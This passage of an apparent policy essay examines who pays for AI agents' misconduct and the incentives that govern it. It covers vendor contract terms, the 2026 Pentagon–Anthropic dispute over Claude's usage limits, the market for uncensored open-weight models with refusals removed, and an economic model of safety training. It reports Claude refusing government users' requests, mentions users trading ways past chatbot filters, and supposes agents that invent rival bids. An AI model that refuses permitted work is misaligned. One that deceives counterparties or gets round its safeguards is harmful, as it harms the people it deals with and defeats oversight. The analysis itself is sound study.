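
In the opening section's example, a company bought the restrained agent if it bore more than two thirds of the harm, or more than 42% if it had a brand to protect. If outsiders always sued and won, a deployer that bore 85% of the harm would buy the restrained agent with or without a brand to protect, and one that bore 35% would not buy it either way. Insurance accounts for the difference between these two deployers, provided the premium is the same for both agents.

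But these are shares of the award, not of the total harm, and outsiders do not always sue and win. If they recover only 36% of their losses, as in the same example, a deployer that pays 85% of every award bears about 31% of the total harm, or about 13% with insurance. Both are below 42%, so the deployer would choose the unrestrained agent even under the standard terms. A contract that leaves awards with the deployer can preserve the incentive the law creates, but it cannot make up for victims who never sue.

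How much the provider pays also depends on the size of the claim. Under the $300,000 cap, the provider might have to pay all of a $200,000 award if the deployer could prove a breach. A cap therefore leaves deployers most exposed to their largest losses. This is useful if the aim is to make deployers worry about disasters, but less useful for making them worry about small, repeated lies.

Large customers can ask for better terms, such as a higher cap or an indemnity that covers an agent's acts. OpenAI, for instance, has a separate version of its agreement for US federal buyers. But companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so it is hard to know how often providers agree.

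Published terms are the starting point for negotiations, and their provisions on agents have become less favorable to customers. Google Cloud's change log records its first terms for agentic services on 8 April 2025. ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's clause on responsibility for agents to a change on 30 September 2026, less than two weeks before Google extended the indemnity its customers give it to cover agents. A large buyer may be able to reverse some of these changes, but a mid-sized freight company probably has to accept them.

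### Who has a reason to improve the agent?

Under standard terms, the business that deploys an AI agent pays most of any damages awarded to a third party. This could encourage restraint, because the business has a reason to demand a better-behaved agent. But it could also hinder it, since the developer pays for so little of the harm that it has no reason to improve the agent until customers insist.

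Both are right. For example, suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like the one above, and better training would cost it $10m a year and cut each customer's yearly chance of a $2m claim from 2% to 0.5%. The training would prevent $30m of expected claims a year, so it is clearly worth the cost.

The provider pays at most $300,000 of each claim, so the training saves it no more than $4.5m. It will not spend $10m on the training unless somebody else contributes. Each customer would save $25,500, so customers should be happy to pay an extra $10,000 each, which would cover the whole cost. If every customer had the $1m insurance policy at a fixed premium, each would save only $10,500, barely more than the extra $10,000.

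A provider that bore the losses itself could rely on its own test results, but customers will pay the extra $10,000 only if they believe the training works, and few of them can check. So I find the second reading more convincing for today's market.

A broader indemnity could solve this problem by letting a provider prove that its agent is restrained. Suppose a provider offered to pay every claim over its agent's deception for an extra $15,000 a year. If the agent had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $2m claim, the promise would cost $10,000 per customer on average, and the provider would make money. If the chance were 2%, the promise would cost $40,000, and the provider would lose $25,000 per customer. A provider with an unrestrained agent could not afford to copy the offer, so buyers could trust it without seeing test results.

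The provider would have to guard against customers that stopped supervising their agents or told them to lie. Like the copyright indemnities, its offer could carry conditions, such as requiring customers to keep logs and leave safeguards on, and excluding payment for deception they had ordered. But a provider whose dishonest agent told only lies too small for anyone to sue over could make the same offer at no cost.

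## The US government as a buyer that wanted fewer limits

A freight company has to consider that a haulier might sue, but the US government has less to fear from the people its AI harms. Those people can sue it for negligence only where Congress allows such suits, and the main law allowing them excludes wartime combat and harm suffered abroad. The armed forces also have no customers who could leave. If liability and brand concerns are what make buyers want restraint, the military should want less of it than a company does. In early 2026 it told Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on military use of Claude, and punished the company when it refused.

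### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails and sworn statements to reconstruct what followed. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own models, Claude Gov, with looser rules than commercial customers get. It could use them for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those rules in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

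That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he would treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

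Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on non-military work. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

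### The government's case

Supporters of the government think it should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not Anthropic's board. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a fellow of the America First Policy Institute argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. The department also denied wanting the forbidden uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

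The operational worry was partly about delay, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to respond. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

The department also feared limits it could not see. Michael said Anthropic might quietly train its own moral judgments into the next version of Claude. This is the same problem of hidden restraint that arises in coding jobs, but with soldiers' lives at stake. The worry had some basis, since *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's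 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because training and testing Claude had convinced it that the model was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" is a weak limit because Congress wrote the existing laws before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many people. Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

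The company also disputed that it had a veto. Its two limits were promises in a contract. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it, so they could catch unwelcome changes. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

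This defence makes the limits look less threatening to the government, but also less useful to outsiders. Someone under illegal surveillance would have to rely on the department to keep a promise that Anthropic could not check.

Few people on Anthropic's side argued that the government had to buy Claude. A group of former national security officials, whose brief the Society for the Rule of Law quotes, accepted that the government could choose a different product but objected to it punishing a company for its speech or political values.

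### A split between two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California the case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case. She blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would. She also found that Hegseth had no power to make contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

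The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks.

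The majority read the second law as requiring no hostile intent. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would now count as a risk if it was willing and able to enforce limits that the department thought unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling confuses open licence terms with hostile acts.

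The courts also disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin concluded that it was mainly Anthropic's public criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that it was the refusal of a contract term, not the company's support for regulating AI. All three Washington judges had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus in their April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If the Washington judges are right, a provider that wants to keep its limits risks far more than a lost sale, whereas if Lin is right, a provider that stayed quiet might have lost the contract at worst.

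On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warns that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

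### The terms rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract his department signs, so a rival seeking a new contract would have had to accept "any lawful use" unless he made an exception. The order doesn't bind other departments. In his directive, Trump told them which supplier to avoid, but not which uses their contracts had to allow.

OpenAI reached an agreement in principle with the department within hours of the announcement about Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had guarantees that the military would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The essay *All Lawful Use* reports that observers doubted this because Hegseth had just refused Anthropic the same guarantees. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

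Both companies could be telling the truth. A contract might permit every lawful use and also record that the law, or the department's current policy, rules out these two uses. Altman could fairly call that a guarantee, but it would protect outsiders only until the law or policy changed, whereas Anthropic's terms would have lasted as long as the contract.

### Does this fit the theory?

In the opening section's example, restraint costs $40,000 a year and avoids $60,000 of expected harm to outsiders. A buyer that bore only 5% of that harm and had no brand to protect would gain just $3,000 from restraint, so it would refuse to pay for it. The military is in roughly this position, and the January order is what the theory predicts. The order applied to all vendors and came before the quarrel with Anthropic peaked. The punishment in February is weaker evidence because anger and politics may explain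 it.

However, the department was just as hard to sue during the roughly two years it had used Claude under the same two limits. Its leaders' views had changed since then. Hegseth's order put the new clause under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". A government's demand for restraint seems to depend more on who runs it than on what it might have to pay, so a later administration could insist on stricter limits than any company would.

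Parnell's denial complicates the test further. If the department really didn't want the two forbidden uses, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted it. Its objection was to a supplier setting them. A private company could easily feel the same way. It might pay for an agent whose limits it knows in advance and still refuse to let the provider decide, case by case, what those limits mean.

### Contractors and other customers

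Trump and Hegseth's orders frightened Anthropic's customers. Before Lin blocked the measures, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for a way to drop it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. It made these estimates while asking the court for protection, but the government did not rebut them.

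These customers did not necessarily oppose restraint, but they had a new and potentially powerful reason to avoid a provider that insisted on it. Suppose a contractor faces the same choice as the buyer above but has a brand to protect, so that restraint also avoids $15,000 of expected brand loss. If buying from the restrained provider also carries a 1% yearly chance of losing military work that earns the contractor $5m, that risk adds an expected $50,000 to the cost of restraint, bringing it to $90,000. The contractor would then choose the other provider even if it had to pay for all the harm its agent did.

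The September ruling revived that fear. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor could keep Claude for its civilian work but would have to prove that Claude didn't reach the military systems, so some will find it simpler to use one provider for everything.

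Most companies without government work seem to have stayed with Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. It also overtook OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers in April, less than two months after the ban. These figures rule out a general exodus, but rapid growth could have hidden a sizeable loss. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $3 billion in sales this year, that would be less than a fifth of its revenue in the third quarter alone. Lin's injunction also limited the damage during most of this period. The appeal ruling came five days before the third quarter ended, so it can't explain much of that quarter's slowdown.

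Anthropic still treats the dispute as a danger to its sales. Its prospectus mentions possible lost revenue and disruption from government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company says its reputation could suffer however the case ends, and warns that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. A cautious customer might ask for the right to leave without penalty if the government widened the ban, or for help moving to another model. The warning isn't evidence that many customers have asked for such terms.

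Some consumers may have moved the other way and chosen Claude because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. Total revenue can't show this because it combines subscriptions with much larger sales to businesses. A better test would compare new subscriptions and cancellations at Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks before and after 27 February, then check how many of the new subscribers were still paying six months later. People who switched in protest would be evidence that a provider's refusal can win customers even when it protects people they don't know.

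*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, though it warns investors that it could receive worse treatment in government contracts as a result. Other providers may decide that two clauses in a military contract aren't worth the risk. They could give way there without loosening their commercial products, since a provider can train separate models for a buyer with unusual needs, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But that weakens the hope that the freight company will get an honest agent simply because providers sell much the same model to everyone, since a provider that can make a looser version for the military can also make one for a large enough freight company.

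## Demand for uncensored models among consumers and hobbyists

Private users can get a looser model without asking a provider for one. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can alter the model without the company's oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. People have removed the refusals that companies trained into their models and published thousands of these uncensored versions as free downloads.

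Many refusals don't protect third parties, so people who want uncensored models to avoid those refusals may not want to harm anyone. Their demand may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears against the theory that customers will demand restraint.

### Why people want a model that doesn't refuse

A novelist may need a model that can write convincing dialogue for a murderer. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied posts from 2023 to early 2025 in a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members complained of "paternalistic" filters and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored versions for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play, in which the user and the model act out a sexual story. Some defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography. When the user is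 an adult and the characters are invented adults, it is hard to identify a third party who is harmed.

Other members cared more about privacy and control. One used a language model in therapy and had to run it locally to protect patients. Another had a provider change its model without warning, which broke that member's work. These are reasons to run an open model, not necessarily an uncensored one, but someone who already runs their own model can easily switch to an uncensored version.

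Security researchers have a professional reason to want uncensored models, because they may need a working attack to test a defence. If a model refuses to write one, the flaw may go unnoticed until a criminal finds it.

Some people distrust the companies that decide what a model may say. Forum members suspected that "safety" was a pretext for large firms to capture regulation and keep control of AI. Objections can also target specific political censorship. One of the most liked models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime by Lin, Li and colleagues, is a Chinese model that an American company altered to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors.

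Irritation with refusals is another source of demand, and it isn't limited to the needless refusals that *XSTest* measured. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in an experiment that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial answers. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their views of how it should behave, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. People may therefore resent a justified refusal nearly as much as a needless one.

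Criminals also want these models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Arguments about creative freedom or needless refusals do not justify that use.

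### Counting the models

The most recent count of uncensored models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The firm searched Hugging Face using English, Chinese and Japanese keywords, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, leaving 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets.

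Nobody checked the language model's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The search also missed private collections and other hosting sites. Lin and colleagues, who traced how models descended from one another, had already found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by March 2025. Their definition is broader, because it includes models whose developers never trained them to refuse.

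Redistributors make the repackaged copies by compressing other people's models to run on ordinary home computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users, which is some evidence of demand. Another converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is uncensored. The third has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says its copies persist elsewhere.

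Deleting an original therefore achieves little. Acting against a few redistributors would affect far more of the supply, at least until others replaced them, and a hosting site could do this even if no customer asked for restraint.

The number of uncensored models is a poor measure of how many people want them. Producers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Supply grew because removing refusals had become easier, while public demand presumably didn't almost quadruple that winter.

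### What downloads and apps can show

Downloads should be a better measure of demand, but they are concentrated in a few models. The models in Lin and colleagues' study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for nearly half of these, while about 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads each. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found a similar concentration among altered models, with the top 5% of providers receiving over 60% of downloads. The most popular model in Lin and colleagues' study, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without built-in moderation. Many of its users may have wanted only a small, free model and never asked it for anything that another model would refuse.

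The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a program that fetches the model each time it starts can add thousands of downloads for one user. Downloads can also understate use, since somebody can download a model once and use it every day, or put it behind a website with thousands of visitors. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that it is difficult to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models because they run them locally.

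10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 applications that used such a model, recommended one or selected one by default. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Only 92 applications, under 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

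The 25% is a share of published applications, not of users, so a malware generator that nobody runs counts as much as a popular chatbot. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each on average, so most probably have few users. The figure also leaves out people who write erotica at home, since they have no reason to publish code about it.

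Of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' study, 3,446 were advertised in their descriptions for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, which suggests that far more of the supply caters to entertainment than to hacking. Lin and colleagues count both as malicious functions, a category that includes a good deal of lawful fiction.

### Role-play by volume

Records of what people send to models avoid some of these problems. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investor a16z, analysed OpenRouter's traffic. They measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Role-play accounted for about 52% of open models' tokens, and programming for 15–20%.

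Most of that role-play was not obviously sexual. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If open models had the same mix, adult content would be about 8% of their traffic. The true figure could easily be higher, because the classifier used only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and a story may turn sexual later. The sample also came only from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

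These are open models, and many still have their original refusals. Role-players also use closed models, which handled about 70% of OpenRouter's role-play in May 2025 and still 42% late that year. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found three character-chat apps among the ten largest on the platform in April 2025. One of them relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude, so even dedicated hobbyists were paying for a model from Anthropic, the company best known for safety. The three apps together used 92 billion tokens in a week, compared with 546 billion for the two largest coding apps.

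OpenRouter attracts programmers and enthusiasts, and its data exclude models that people run at home and conversations in ChatGPT's own app. The data may therefore overstate role-play's share of all AI use, while missing much of the uncensored use.

In Reddit communities about AI companions, sexual role-play accounted for less than 8% of posts about relationships, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026). Companionship and romance each had about six times as many posts. These figures may understate interest in sexual role-play, because some of the forums ban explicit material and people may do things with a chatbot that they don't discuss with strangers.

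Users who complain about how chatbots handle sexual content mostly want fewer restrictions. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined posts about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Some users were annoyed that characters turned conversations sexual, but far more were frustrated that filters cut scenes short, and some traded advice on getting past the filters. Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic features but restored them after users protested.

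### Paying for permission

Some companies charge for access to uncensored models. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored text model and $0.50 for an uncensored role-play model. Venice.ai commissioned one of its models from a well-known hobbyist, and redistributors then made 73 copies that anyone can download. Buyers who could get something similar for free are presumably paying for convenience.

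Lin and colleagues checked 188 AI applications listed in online directories and found that 52 used uncensored models. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If 14,000 users paid, the service would take in about $3.4 million a year, enough to support a small firm but a negligible amount for OpenAI.

### Why liability hardly touches a private user

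A company that deploys an agent has a registered address, money, insurers and a name that customers recognise. A hobbyist running a model at home has few of these, and anyone the model harms may never learn who ran it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an uncensored model adds a 1% yearly chance of doing a stranger $50,000 of harm, for instance by spreading a convincing false accusation. A restrained model would avoid this expected harm of $500 a year. Victims identify the user one time in ten, and the user can pay at most $10,000, so the user bears an expected $10 a year, or 2% of the harm. If the restrained model's mistaken refusals are a $60 nuisance each year, a selfish user picks the uncensored model, although the restrained one would make people $440 a year better off in total.

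Hobbyists have no brand to protect, no purchasing department to ask for test results, and no manager who might be embarrassed in front of a board. That leaves conscience, which probably restrains most people, and criminal law. The threat of prison deters even people who have no assets, but only if they expect to be caught.

The calculation is different for the novelist because there is no expected harm on either side. The weak mechanism matters only for the minority of uses that have a victim.

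### OpenAI's adult mode

Companies that sell to consumers are much easier to find than their customers, and OpenAI's plans for erotica show how much pressure such companies can face. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI first promised the feature for December, then for early 2026, and in March put it on hold indefinitely.

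OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI's age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it could have let through roughly 12 million of the 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some staff doubted that the product fitted the company's mission.

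Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web, drawing on Financial Times reporting, adds that the company was courting business customers and that investors preferred business products. If so, corporate buyers' concern for their own reputations helped restrain a consumer product they would not use themselves. Demand from businesses can therefore protect people outside the business market, as long as the same provider serves both.

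Customers' demand for restraint does not fully explain this decision. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also mentions the executives' wish to drop side projects and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, into how chatbots affect children. In addition, the people mainly at risk were ChatGPT's own users, not outsiders in the sense used here.

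The adult-content feature has not come back. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied. Meanwhile, OpenAI has been adding limits for young users. In August it began trying to enrol them all automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that promised guardrails were failing (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In November OpenAI introduced new tools to detect images of child sexual abuse, which it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

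### App stores, payment firms and parents

Smaller companies have to get past gatekeepers too. Apple bars apps with overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google's store has a similar ban, so a company that wants to sell explicit role-play usually has to do it through a website, where it needs a way to take payments. In May 2025 a card processor stopped serving a large site for sharing image-generation models because of its explicit content. A little like the insurers discussed earlier, the processor had its own reputation and its relations with the card networks to consider, and it could impose a condition on a business whose customers wanted none.

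Pressure from parents has also led companies to change their products. In November 2025, Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits from bereaved families, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that American state lawmakers were considering tighter rules for companion chatbots and sexual AI content at around the same time.

All these pressures act on companies, so they work on ChatGPT, work less well on a small website that accepts cryptocurrency, and don't work at all on a model file that somebody has already downloaded. They also mainly target sexual content and harm to children, so an app store would remove an explicit chatbot long before it noticed a polite one that helped its user deceive a landlord.

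Still, most people use services that respond to this pressure. ChatGPT's users under 18 alone outnumber the paid role-play service's active users by about 7,000 to one. Running a model at home is hard to learn and often gives weaker results, and members of the forum Lee and colleagues studied cited both as reasons not to do it. Some consumers may even prefer a provider with firm limits, and there was a hint of this in the reaction to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

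### Do the two markets stay apart?

Demand for uncensored models is relevant to business agents because it appears to extend beyond hobbyists. Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied sold businesses customised open models and installed them on the customers' premises. About a third of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found were for cybersecurity or document processing, which seem more like work than hobbies. A law firm, for example, could reasonably want a model that won't refuse to summarise violent evidence.

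None of this shows that companies are using uncensored models on a large scale. The sellers in Lee and colleagues' study dealt in open models generally. 10a Labs did not try to identify the people behind any application, so a document tool, for example, may have been a student's project rather than a company's.

Self-run models are common on the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research arm) and the search firm Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models outside the monitoring that large platforms provide. The machines were on both commercial cloud services and home connections. Nearly half could call tools, for instance to run code or contact other systems, so they could act as agents. But most of the machines ran the same handful of models, and the study's figures don't separate uncensored versions from ordinary ones, or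 companies from hobbyists.

Capability and legal risk keep the consumer and business markets apart for now. About 41% of the altered models in 10a Labs' collection are sized for laptops and home graphics cards, and a model that small would struggle to run thousands of negotiations without supervision. This barrier may not last, since Bengio and colleagues report that open models have been catching up with the best closed ones. Companies also have more to lose than consumers do. Grok already had few business customers when its scandals broke, whatever the reason, and a firm that knowingly installed a model advertised as having no limits would give a plaintiff's lawyer strong evidence against it.

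Employees can bypass the second barrier without telling anyone. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Most of these tools were presumably mainstream assistants, but a programmer who runs an uncensored model at home for fiction could easily use it at the office when the approved model refuses a task.

Suppose a dispatcher at the freight company uses an uncensored model to write tougher messages to hauliers, and the model invents a rival bid. The haulier would sue the company, which would probably be liable for messages its employee sent for work. The company would have no indemnity, no vendor to blame and perhaps no log. That gives it a strong reason to ban such models from its computers, but the ban wouldn't stop the dispatcher from using one on a personal phone.

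## Whether restraint needs few providers or only demanding customers

A company that bans uncensored models from its offices protects itself without any agreement among providers. If enough buyers were as demanding, providers would have to compete on restraint, and the number of providers would hardly matter. Economic theory gives this idea some support. But buyers' demands depend on how much of the harm they pay for, which varies too much for demand alone to set a minimum standard.

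### A model of who pays for safety training

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses an industry in which one provider sells an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the resulting fines or damage to its reputation. The provider bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

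Events happen in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each company bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The companies compete, each choosing how much to sell.

At every step the participants maximise their own profit, knowing what has happened so far and anticipating what comes next. A company's cost for each unit it sells is

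cost = a + b ÷ (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

- *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that remain.
- *b* is the extra accident cost that comes from imperfect training.
- *k* is the number of examples the company uses for its own safety training.
- *n* is the number the provider uses. The 1 added to it stands for the safety the model had to begin with.
- *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the company's work.
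- *β*, above 0, measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

Suppose *b* is $4 and both *ρ* and *β* are 0.5. If the provider trains on 10,000 examples, those examples are worth about 100 of the company's own, and accidents add 40 cents to the cost of each unit. The company can halve that to 20 cents by training on 300 examples of its own, but it needs another 1,200 to reach 10 cents.

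### Why rivals spend more and the provider less

Tsoy finds that competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that company but not the industry as a whole. With five companies selling fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* still at 0.5, the formulas imply up to 76% more safety training than the industry would choose if it acted as one. That is slightly less than would be best for the companies and their customers together, leaving aside harm that the companies don't pay for. Competition pushes training above that level only if the services are more alike or there are more companies.

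The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little in training. Training makes every customer safer, but the provider has to bargain for a share of what each customer saves. If it gets half of the gain through flat subscription fees, and *ρ* is again 0.5, it trains on only about a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. The companies would pay for more training if they all contributed, but each negotiates its own fee.

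When a provider does less safety training, companies can add their own. In Tsoy's model, they add less when the provider does more, but the combined amount doesn't fall. The freight company has no engineers to train a model, though, so it would get a less safe agent.

### Harm that never reaches the companies

Tsoy considers only fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes, the kind of shared risk that Pinter's model covers.

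For outsiders, it matters more that *b* includes only the accident costs that companies pay. If a company bears 30% of the harm instead of 80%, *b* falls to three eighths of its former value, and with *β* at 0.5 the company wants only about half as much safety training. A company that bears none of the harm wants no safety training.

A less obvious problem with *a* comes from Tsoy's assumption that safety training never makes a model less useful, because it only moves the model closer to the behaviour that costs the company least. For a travel agency, that behaviour probably includes giving correct legal advice. For the freight company, it might include inventing rival bids, so more training of this kind could make the agent better at deceiving people.

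In an appendix, Tsoy also considers harm to consumers that the companies do not pay for. This harm changes how much training would be best for society, but not how much the companies choose. It does not always raise the best amount, because a safer model lowers companies' costs, so they sell more. If training can prevent only a small part of the harm, the extra sales may cause more harm than the training prevents.

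Tsoy also considers what happens if the law moves existing liability from the companies to the provider, much as the applicants in Mobley are trying to hold Workday responsible. Safety investment stays the same, and the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. In theory, it therefore makes little difference to safety whether victims sue the vendor or its customers. But this version assumes that the companies and the provider bargain over both safety training and fees, which customers on standard terms don't do.

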